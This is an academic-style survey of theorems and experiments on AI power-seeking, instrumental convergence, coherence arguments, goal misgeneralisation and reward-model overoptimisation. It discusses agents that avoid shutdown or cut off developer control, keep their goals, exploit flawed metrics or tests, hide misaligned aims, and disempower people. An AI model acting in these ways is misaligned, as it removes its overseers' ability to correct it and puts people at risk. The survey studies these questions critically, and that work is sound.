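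Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that plentiful energy in space isn't enough reason to expect a powerful AI system to leave humanity alone, because the system could take resources from both space and Earth. It would leave the Earth's resources alone only if taking them would use up more than it gained. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about a hundred million joules of chemical energy in living matter. In the model, the agent also trades and cooperates with people, but only while it gains more that way than by force.

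Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the mathematics is simple, and the conclusion holds only where there is a "cheap lunch", meaning that the agent can take resources without a net loss. People who defend their region can make the agent use more resources than it would gain, although a powerful enough agent might overcome them. The model also assumes that the agent knows the results of all its actions and stands outside the world it acts on. This makes self-preservation awkward to represent, which they list among the model's shortcomings.

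In the earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that agents indifferent to people obviously might treat them badly, just as Thorstad grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. The interesting case is an agent that does care about people. Designers can give the human region a large weight, and the agent will then move resources into it. Thorstad also suggests reducing the value of any act according to the probability that people would judge it catastrophic.

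But a large weight on H is not enough to protect it. In the last row of the table, the agent gives H a large weight and still spoils it because it values 1s where the people value a pattern, which is another case of a flawed metric. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that an agent's preferences about the human region would differ from people's own. Thorstad is right that their theorems, which show what a maximiser does with resources once its values are fixed, don't support this assumption.

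### Power as a range of reachable states

Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). The paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and rules for which state comes next, given only the present state and the action. Each state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

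Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions. In Thorstad's simplified presentation, the formula is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward under the best policy from state *s*, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

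For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to A or B. Shutdown, A and B are end states, so the agent stays forever in whichever one it reaches. In this case, the power of shutdown reduces to the average reward for being shut down, and the power of the corridor reduces to the average of the higher of the two rewards at A and B. If each end state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others, shutdown has a power of ½ and the corridor has a power of ⅔.

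Suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so that its brief time in the corridor doesn't matter. It will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the three end states. Let the rewards be 1, 2 and 3, with every order equally likely. Two of the six possible orders give shutdown the 3, so shutdown is best one time in three and entering the corridor is best two times in three. The same odds hold for any three different rewards, including random ones, as long as swapping them between states leaves their probabilities unchanged. Statisticians call such rewards exchangeable. With nine end states beyond the corridor instead of two, shutdown would be best only one time in ten.

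The general theorems compare everything the agent could do after each action, rather than counting end states. One action keeps at least as many options open as another if, after some renaming of states, every pattern of future visits that the second allows is also possible after the first. If the agent can reach each action's options only by taking that action, the action with more options tends to be optimal. "Tends" refers to the different ways of shuffling rewards among the states. Whatever probabilities an observer starts with for the reward functions, at least as many shuffles make the action with more options more likely to be optimal than the other as make it less likely.

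Two later papers relax the assumption that the agent is optimal for a reward function that an observer knows nothing about. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, including imperfect ones. The extended argument depends on someone being able to redirect the decision-making process towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the reward it learns from. *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) assumes that a trained agent has acquired some goal that fits the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a situation that did not arise in training.

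### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. One objection, which Thorstad calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe needs a claim about disempowering humanity. Resisting shutdown does not show that an agent wants to take over, even though an agent that wanted to take over would presumably resist shutdown.

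Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which give the distant future nearly full weight tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad considers two ways of getting from the theorems to this conjecture. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open. But disempowering people could also close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with, and an agent that wants to keep some options need not want to keep as many as possible regardless of what it must give up. The second is to define keeping options open as seeking power. But power in this sense is only a good position from which to pursue one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

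This objection holds for catastrophic pursuit, which the theorems do not establish, but it has less force against the narrower worry about control. An agent that avoids shutdown can prevent its developers from correcting its other flaws, as the delivery agent did by cutting the link. This resistance would matter even if the agent never sought anything beyond its own task.

### Counting goals

Thorstad's other two objections concern the method of counting reward functions. In the first, a developer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Because Dreamland contains more states than the rest of the world, the theorem implies that most agents tend to enter it. If Dreamland has ten states and there are two other end states, an agent with exchangeable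 rewards would end up in Dreamland ten times in twelve.

Thorstad poses a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat them as a single state, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

The second answer is more plausible. If the agent gives all ten Dreamland states the same reward, Dreamland is best only one time in three, just as ordinary shutdown was. The result depends on which differences matter to the agent, and that can't be determined from the model. If the agent saw no difference between A and B, it would be equally arbitrary to treat them as different. Treating them as the same would make shutdown best half the time.

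A defender of the shutdown result can appeal to what developers want from their agents. A delivery agent can't deliver parcels in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown must set the goal back. This supports the claim that avoiding shutdown is useful without counting states, but only for goals of that kind. Whether the agent then resists shutdown depends on the drawbacks of resisting and on what else it values.

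Thorstad's last objection is that a fact about shuffled goals is not enough to predict what a particular agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though many rearrangements of those values would favour staying on, because it acts on the values it has. Predicting its behaviour from the rearrangements requires assuming that it could easily have had one of them instead.

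Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help to cross the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were shuffled between the two actions, half the possible results would favour robbery. With two more options, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, three quarters would favour some crime. But the extra options do not make Thorstad more likely to commit a crime, because people do not acquire their values by shuffling.

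The analogy shows that the share of goals that favour an action is not the probability that a real agent will take it. Krakovna and Kramár partly answer this objection by leaving out goals that conflict with the training rewards, but they still have to assume how likely training is to produce each of the remaining goals, and there may be many. Thorstad expects training to give capable systems fairly decent values, and counting arguments cannot settle whether it will.

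### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that developers who do not design an agent's desires carefully are in effect drawing them at random. A "world" in Gallow's model is a complete way for things to turn out, and the agent's desires assign each world a number for how much the agent values it. A random draw meets three conditions. First, the expected number is the same for every world. Second, a world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected number as the same amount below it. Third, learning one world's number gives no information about another's.

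Gallow then asks which act the agent's desires are likely to favour in a given decision. In a one-off choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be better, whatever the acts are, so a random agent is as likely to prefer its own destruction as its survival. With more than two acts, or with further choices to come, Gallow finds three biases. A bias here means only that an act is more likely to be chosen than if the agent picked at random.

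The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. No two acts share a possible world, and the values of the worlds follow the same normal distribution. The value of the certain act varies more, because each uncertain act averages over four worlds, whose high and low values tend to cancel out. The certain act is therefore the most likely to be best and the most likely to be worst. It is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. An agent that made itself more intelligent might leave more to chance, since it could find it hard to predict what it would do afterwards.

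In many decisions the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose that if it keeps them, it can later choose between *a* and *b*, and if it changes them, it will certainly choose *a*. Keeping them is better if at least one of the two worlds it could then reach is better than the one that follows the change. If the values the agent assigns to these three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, this happens two times in three, by the same arithmetic as in the shutdown and corridor examples.

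Finally, the agent favours acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which each day has its own prize, and the agent can either take that day's prize and end the game, or wait. If there are five equally uncertain prizes, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of four in five.

Gallow stresses that this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can choose a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so random desires will usually favour playing. Similarly, a world without people might offer the agent fewer choices, because people force it to make decisions. Even when a bias makes an act more likely, the act may still be very unlikely. For example, people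 asked to pick a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but hardly anyone picks 500 million.

Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "some grains of truth" but gives at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. One reply is that the result about one-off decisions leaves out preparation for later choices, which is the purpose of most instrumental subgoals. Gallow extends the result to agents that choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two such plans, but almost every agent could still take the same first step.

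Suppose an agent can raise or lower the temperature of a room by one degree. If it first builds a better heater and cooler, it can change the temperature by ten degrees. Either way, it has two final options, heating or cooling. Half of all agents want the room as hot as possible, and the rest want it as cold as possible. For any two complete plans, such as "build, then heat" and "heat by one degree", half the agents prefer one and half prefer the other, yet every agent builds the equipment first.

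This example breaks Gallow's third condition, because an agent that likes a rise of one degree will like a rise of ten even more. If the agents valued the four possible temperatures independently, only half of them would build the equipment. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether agents value similar worlds similarly. People usually do, and a designer who wants a useful machine would probably build one that does. The roulette example assumes the same condition, so the agent is as likely to favour a world in which it dies on the third round as one in which it lives. Dropping the condition makes preparation a more common subgoal, but how common depends on the goals and the decision. Gallow makes no assumption about which decisions real systems are likely to face.

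### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because it then no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue.

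An online discussion of the paper, in which Southan took part, includes an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day but does not press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. According to Southan and colleagues, she is not irrational on either day, because she works towards the goal while she has it and no longer has it when she leaves the wall unfinished.

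One might reply that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that moment she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it, so pressing the button is a necessary means to her present goal. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that an agent normally should not deprive itself of the means to its goal, but they make an exception when the means is continuing to have the goal, because the agent then fails to achieve the goal only after it has stopped caring about it.

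Whether the exception is reasonable depends on how the agent judges its future. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips today and ten tomorrow, but can change its goal tonight to baking cakes. If it cares only about today's paperclips, it has no reason to avoid the change. If it judges both days by its current goal, it keeps that goal, because keeping it yields 20 paperclips and changing it yields only 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, it has a reason to switch to the easiest goal it can find.

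An expected-utility maximiser with a fixed ranking of outcomes judges the future by its present goal. The reply succeeds for such an agent, and the exception amounts to redefining the agent. Southan responded in the discussion that the paper does not predict what AI systems will do. Southan agreed that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely, and found it plausible that AI systems would have preferences that lead them to protect their goals. The argument does show that means-rationality in the narrow sense is not enough for goal preservation. The agent must also care now about outcomes that will come after its goal might have changed.

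### Comparing positions by power

Tarsney tries to state the general claim about power more precisely, without assuming that an agent collects rewards at every step. In this model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each position in the tree lets the agent choose from a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

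Tarsney models an agent that maximises expected utility and has a randomly drawn utility function. The draw has to meet only weak conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes must not change a function's probability, no range of utility functions can be ruled out in advance, and the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the value of one outcome to be independent of another's.

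"A wider range" can mean several things, and Tarsney compares four.

| Sense in which position A gives more power than B | What it requires | A random agent's choice between them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and some others | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its edge | Almost certain to choose A |
| Inclusion after relabelling | As for inclusion, once some outcomes have swapped names | At least as likely to choose A |
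| Interiority after relabelling | As for interiority, once some outcomes have swapped names | More likely to choose A |

Survival roughly fits these definitions. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery available, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power may give an agent more power in the sense of interiority, because they raise its chance of success whatever its goal. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney admits that all these cases involve some idealisation.

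An agent may also accept a risk to gain power. Suppose its present position is worth 0.6 to it and a more powerful one 0.8, but a failed attempt to gain that power would leave it with an outcome worth 0. It should try if the probability of failure is below one quarter. This helps to answer Gallow's complaint that some claims about power are trivial, because an agent that will give something up or take risks for power may behave quite differently from one that accepts power only when doing so requires no sacrifice or risk.

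However, real positions rarely stand in any of these relations, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no single measure both ranks every position by power and predicts which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

With three outcomes, the proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent removes an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with a probability of ½ each. In the second, the agent raises an outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

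| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome | Better position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | Remove |
| 1, 0, 0 | ½ | 3/5 | Boost |

An agent with the utilities in the first row mainly needs to avoid one bad outcome, while an agent with those in the second row mainly needs a better chance of one good outcome. If nearly all random agents resemble the first, whichever outcome is bad for each of them, most will prefer to remove an outcome. If nearly all resemble the second, most will prefer to make one more likely. Both possibilities satisfy Tarsney's conditions, so no ranking of the two positions predicts the choice in both cases.

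Assuming more about the goals makes a prediction possible. If utilities are rescaled so that the worst outcome is 0, the best is 1 and the middle one is *m*, removing the worst gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2 and boosting the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removal is better if *m* is above ⅓. If the three original utilities are independent and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, removal is better for two agents in three. The concept of power alone does not yield this prediction without an assumption about how the utilities arise.

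Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but a position close to it is nearly as attractive. If some future agents have a good chance of reaching such a position, most goals will give them some reason to try, and the gaps in the ranking matter much less.

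Whether an agent should seek power depends on what it can expect otherwise. Suppose success would bring it close to its best outcome, worth 1, and failure would bring its worst, worth 0. An agent that can expect 0.9 without seeking power should try only if its chance of success is above about 90 per cent, while one that can expect only 0.2 should try if the chance is above about 20 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many strong rivals, where bids for power are risky and nobody can hope to control everything.

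An agent can also gain power without taking it away from others. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict when they want different things and refuse to give way, because one can then be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot stop it. Tarsney leaves open how often a power-seeking agent would have a reason to disempower others.

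## Whether AI systems pursue goals in the way the models assume

Most of the theorems about metrics and power describe an agent that ranks outcomes by one stable function and picks whatever ranks highest. Neth notes that modelling AI systems this way is controversial, and sets the question aside. The usual defence of the assumption goes back to Omohundro, who argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources.

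### The money pump

Suppose a delivery agent prefers a red van to a blue one, a blue van to a green one, and a green van to a red one. It will give up one point to swap its van for one it prefers. It starts with the red van and 8 points.

1. A dealer offers it the green van for the red one. It prefers green to red, so it pays a point and has 7 left.
2. The dealer offers the blue van for the green one. It pays again and has 6.
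3. The dealer offers the red van for the blue one. It pays again and has 5.

The agent now has the van it started with and three fewer points, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. An agent that ranked the vans in a single order would stop trading once it had its favourite.

Writers on AI risk often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern to get from this example to expected utility. According to the theorem, an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries and certain outcomes meet four conditions.

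- Completeness. Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the remaining chance leads to the same third option in both cases.
- Continuity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B and risk C for a high enough chance of A, but not for a very low one.

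As Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, the theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. It also gives no reason to expect a machine to meet its conditions. Applying it to advanced AI therefore requires the further claims that violating any condition exposes an agent to a money pump and that advanced systems will avoid money pumps.

### Bales's objections

The philosopher Adam Bales rejects both claims in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025). Nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk of a very bad outcome, which may be unwise but does not guarantee a loss.

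Bales also doubts that competition will remove every inconsistency. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are consistent. If three directors rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies survive this because a money pump does no harm unless someone knows about the inconsistency and can exploit it. Consistent preferences would not protect an AI system against fraud or threats, and making them fully consistent takes computing power that developers could use for other abilities.

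His last objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, is more damaging to predictions about behaviour. The agent that traded in a circle might have valued having a green van after the first trade, a blue one after the second and a red one after the third. Calling it an expected-utility maximiser therefore predicts nothing until someone restricts what it could value. The power-seeking theorems also need such restrictions, which are assumptions about how goals are distributed.

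Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency, especially in situations that a system meets often and where others could exploit it. This is reasonable, but it supports an approximate model of an agent's choices rather than a general law.

### Agents that leave some options unranked

Thornley focuses on completeness. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once it came with a dollar.

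A gap can also lead to a loss. The person might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. But their preferences do not require them to make the second swap. They can keep the album by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness. It never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

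A critic in the online discussion of the essay proved that an agent which puts a price on every switch between situations must avoid cycles if nobody can money-pump it. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that ruling out cycles does not make an agent an expected-utility maximiser. The two agreed that the case for AI risk also needs an argument that the system will have goals.

The best answer to Thornley is that an agent with gaps in its preferences may miss gains even if it avoids losses. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while Lorell ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Either can veto a swap, so as a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others.

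Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. One or the other vetoes each swap, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If they agree in advance to allow both swaps, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half, which both prefer. When one kind of offer is more common, they can use a random device to decide whether to allow it. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to commit to more complete ones, and so to become utility maximisers. They present this argument as a sketch, and it assumes that the agents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement.

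Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies with a rule under which the agent compares whole plans and never picks one that is worse than another available plan. Petersen proves that this prevents both sure losses and missed gains, even under uncertainty, while leaving gaps in the agent's preferences. In the pizza example, a pair following this rule would not refuse both swaps, because allowing both is better for each of them. They could still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni in a single choice. If such an agent meets options it had never considered, some gaps in its preferences may close in practice, but Petersen proves that others will remain.

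Avoiding waste therefore gives an agent good reason to avoid cycles and to plan ahead, but does not require it to rank everything.

### Preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistent existing systems' preferences are by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. Larger models were more decisive, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle. But the models could answer only "A" or "B", so they could not report a gap in their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes the same criticism of the forced choices that developers use to collect human preferences.

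Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3 per cent of these series, meaning that no version did worse in the comparisons than a less desirable one. The figure rose to 58.6 per cent when the model could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. These scores exaggerate the inconsistency, because one small dip is enough to fail a series. Still, they do not support the idea that consistency simply grows with scale.

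Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer for every pair. The model gave that answer at least nine times in ten for every pair in only 8 sets. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers across all its sets, four of the five models seemed to have a stable ranking. The researchers tested the models without extended reasoning, which might have changed the results.

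### Reward and goals

Developers can tell a finished agent to increase a metric, or they can use the metric as the reward in training. Using it as the reward does not necessarily make it the agent's goal, as Alexander Turner, who led the work on power as a range of reachable states, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. The essay argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A delivery agent rewarded with points might therefore come to care about parcels and doorsteps rather than the points counter.

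This makes tampering with the counter a less obvious outcome of training. It also means that a correct reward may not produce the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for something other than what its training rewarded.

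In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through a maze that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

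*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that values keys for their own sake may collect them too early, but it still opens chests, so it scores nearly as well as one that values only chests. Training in these mazes therefore gives an agent little reason to learn the difference between the two goals. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours and scores worse.

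More varied training can help. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level because the coin it was meant to collect was always there. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level. These fixes are easiest when developers know which two goals to separate.

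These results are also evidence against the assumption that a trained agent has one stable goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their coin agent that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that predicted reward. They infer goals from behaviour, and more than one goal may fit the same behaviour.

### Whether understanding prevents crude goals

Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals, but doubts that they will be bad enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. Thorstad describes two more serious kinds of misalignment. Catastrophic underweighting means treating some form of human disempowerment as far less bad than it is. Rapid swamping means valuing something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowerment.

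For example, suppose a delivery agent could deliver 1,000 extra parcels by taking control of the roads away from people. Its designers want each parcel to count as 1 and the loss of human control as −1,000,000. If the agent counts the loss as only −500, it takes control because it underweights the loss. If it counts the loss correctly but values each parcel at 2,000, the parcels are worth 2,000,000 and swamp the loss. Swamping could not happen if the total value of parcels levelled off below a million.

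Thorstad draws on an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models understand morality well enough to be much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal. Russell imagined a system that, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, citing the harm to people. Thorstad adds that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake, and that the clearest examples of misgeneralisation come from very simple systems.

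This is a good reply to stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally. It is weaker when the metric is part of training, because training reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not the system understands that people would object. A system can also understand what people want without being motivated to act on it. In later experiments and incidents, models have exploited tests while recognising that the designers would not want them to. And as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason not to reveal this, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence that a system has no such aim.

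*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) describes a related experiment on whether models do better work for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models were asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see the promise favoured the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly in 51.2 per cent of decided pairs, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the equivalent figure to 76.8 per cent.

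The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and their work did get worse when the promised funding was for something harmful. Still, the result suggests that a model may rank disturbing outcomes highly without working to bring them about, and may give admirable answers without being guided by good values in its work.

### What each concern requires

Proxy failure can occur whether or not AI systems pursue goals in the way the models assume, because it can arise in any process that selects for a high score. A search algorithm, a university department or a network that has learned only habits could all sacrifice what the metric leaves out. The other conditions still matter, including a shared budget and enough optimisation pressure.

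Instrumental convergence requires an agent that plans towards outcomes, with the foresight Carlsmith described, and has a goal that lasts long enough to make preparation worthwhile. It does not require complete preferences, since an agent that cannot choose between the egg and the album may still clearly prefer getting either one to being switched off first. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would also need to be as severely misaligned as Thorstad describes and have an opportunity to act on that misalignment.

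The keys-and-chests agent gathers a resource but does not meet the requirement. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would stop once it had enough for the remaining ones.

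## Experiments on optimising a flawed measure

The theorems about proxy metrics do not determine how much optimisation it takes before true utility starts to fall. Experiments on language models give some answers, because developers already train these models against a proxy. People choose the better of two answers, and a separate network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then optimise the language model for the reward model's score.

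### Learned reward models

Finding the point where a higher score stops meaning a better answer would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced people with a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

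In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. A larger *n* means more optimisation pressure. The researchers measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If *d* is its square root, the gold score closely follows the curve

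R(d) = d(α − βd).

The starting model's average score is set at zero. The coefficient α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β how quickly over-optimisation undoes the improvement. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. Beyond d = 10, they are worse.

With these coefficients, picking the best of 4 answers gives a gold score of 0.73, the best of 1,000 gives 1.84 and the best of 60,000 gives 2.16. The score would peak at about 200 billion answers. The researchers used at most 60,000 and still saw gold scores fall with some proxies, so those proxies were worse than this hypothetical one. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for larger numbers.

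The other method was reinforcement learning, where the fitted curve is d(α − β log d). This curve also rises and then falls, but both changes take more KL divergence than with best-of-n selection. The same distance from the starting model therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

More labels and larger proxies led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy any sooner in this limited test.

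If the proxy's errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, instead of falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation still occurs. The share of answers that GPT-4 preferred over reference answers rose and then fell, and the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for the tendency to produce longer answers did not help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

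Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. They first proved a limit in a simplified model where the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The average gain over the starting model can be no more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, *K* is the largest KL divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the limit. For example, if *p* is one in a hundred and *M* is 300,000, the threshold is a KL divergence of about 8.7, which corresponds to picking the best of roughly 16,000 answers.

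Aouad and colleagues then ran a larger version of the 2022 experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The highest gold score they could reach grew very slowly, roughly in line with the square root of log *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to this, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve using log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The result held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

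Both experiments show how a proxy departs from the gold model it learned from. The gold model is itself a proxy for human preferences, and neither experiment tests how well it matches them. The gold model might give a high score to an answer that would mislead people, and the answer would then count as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to be tested.

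### Feedback from users

Developers can also optimise for ratings from a chatbot's users. These are free, but users may approve of answers that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that other language models, playing the users, had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

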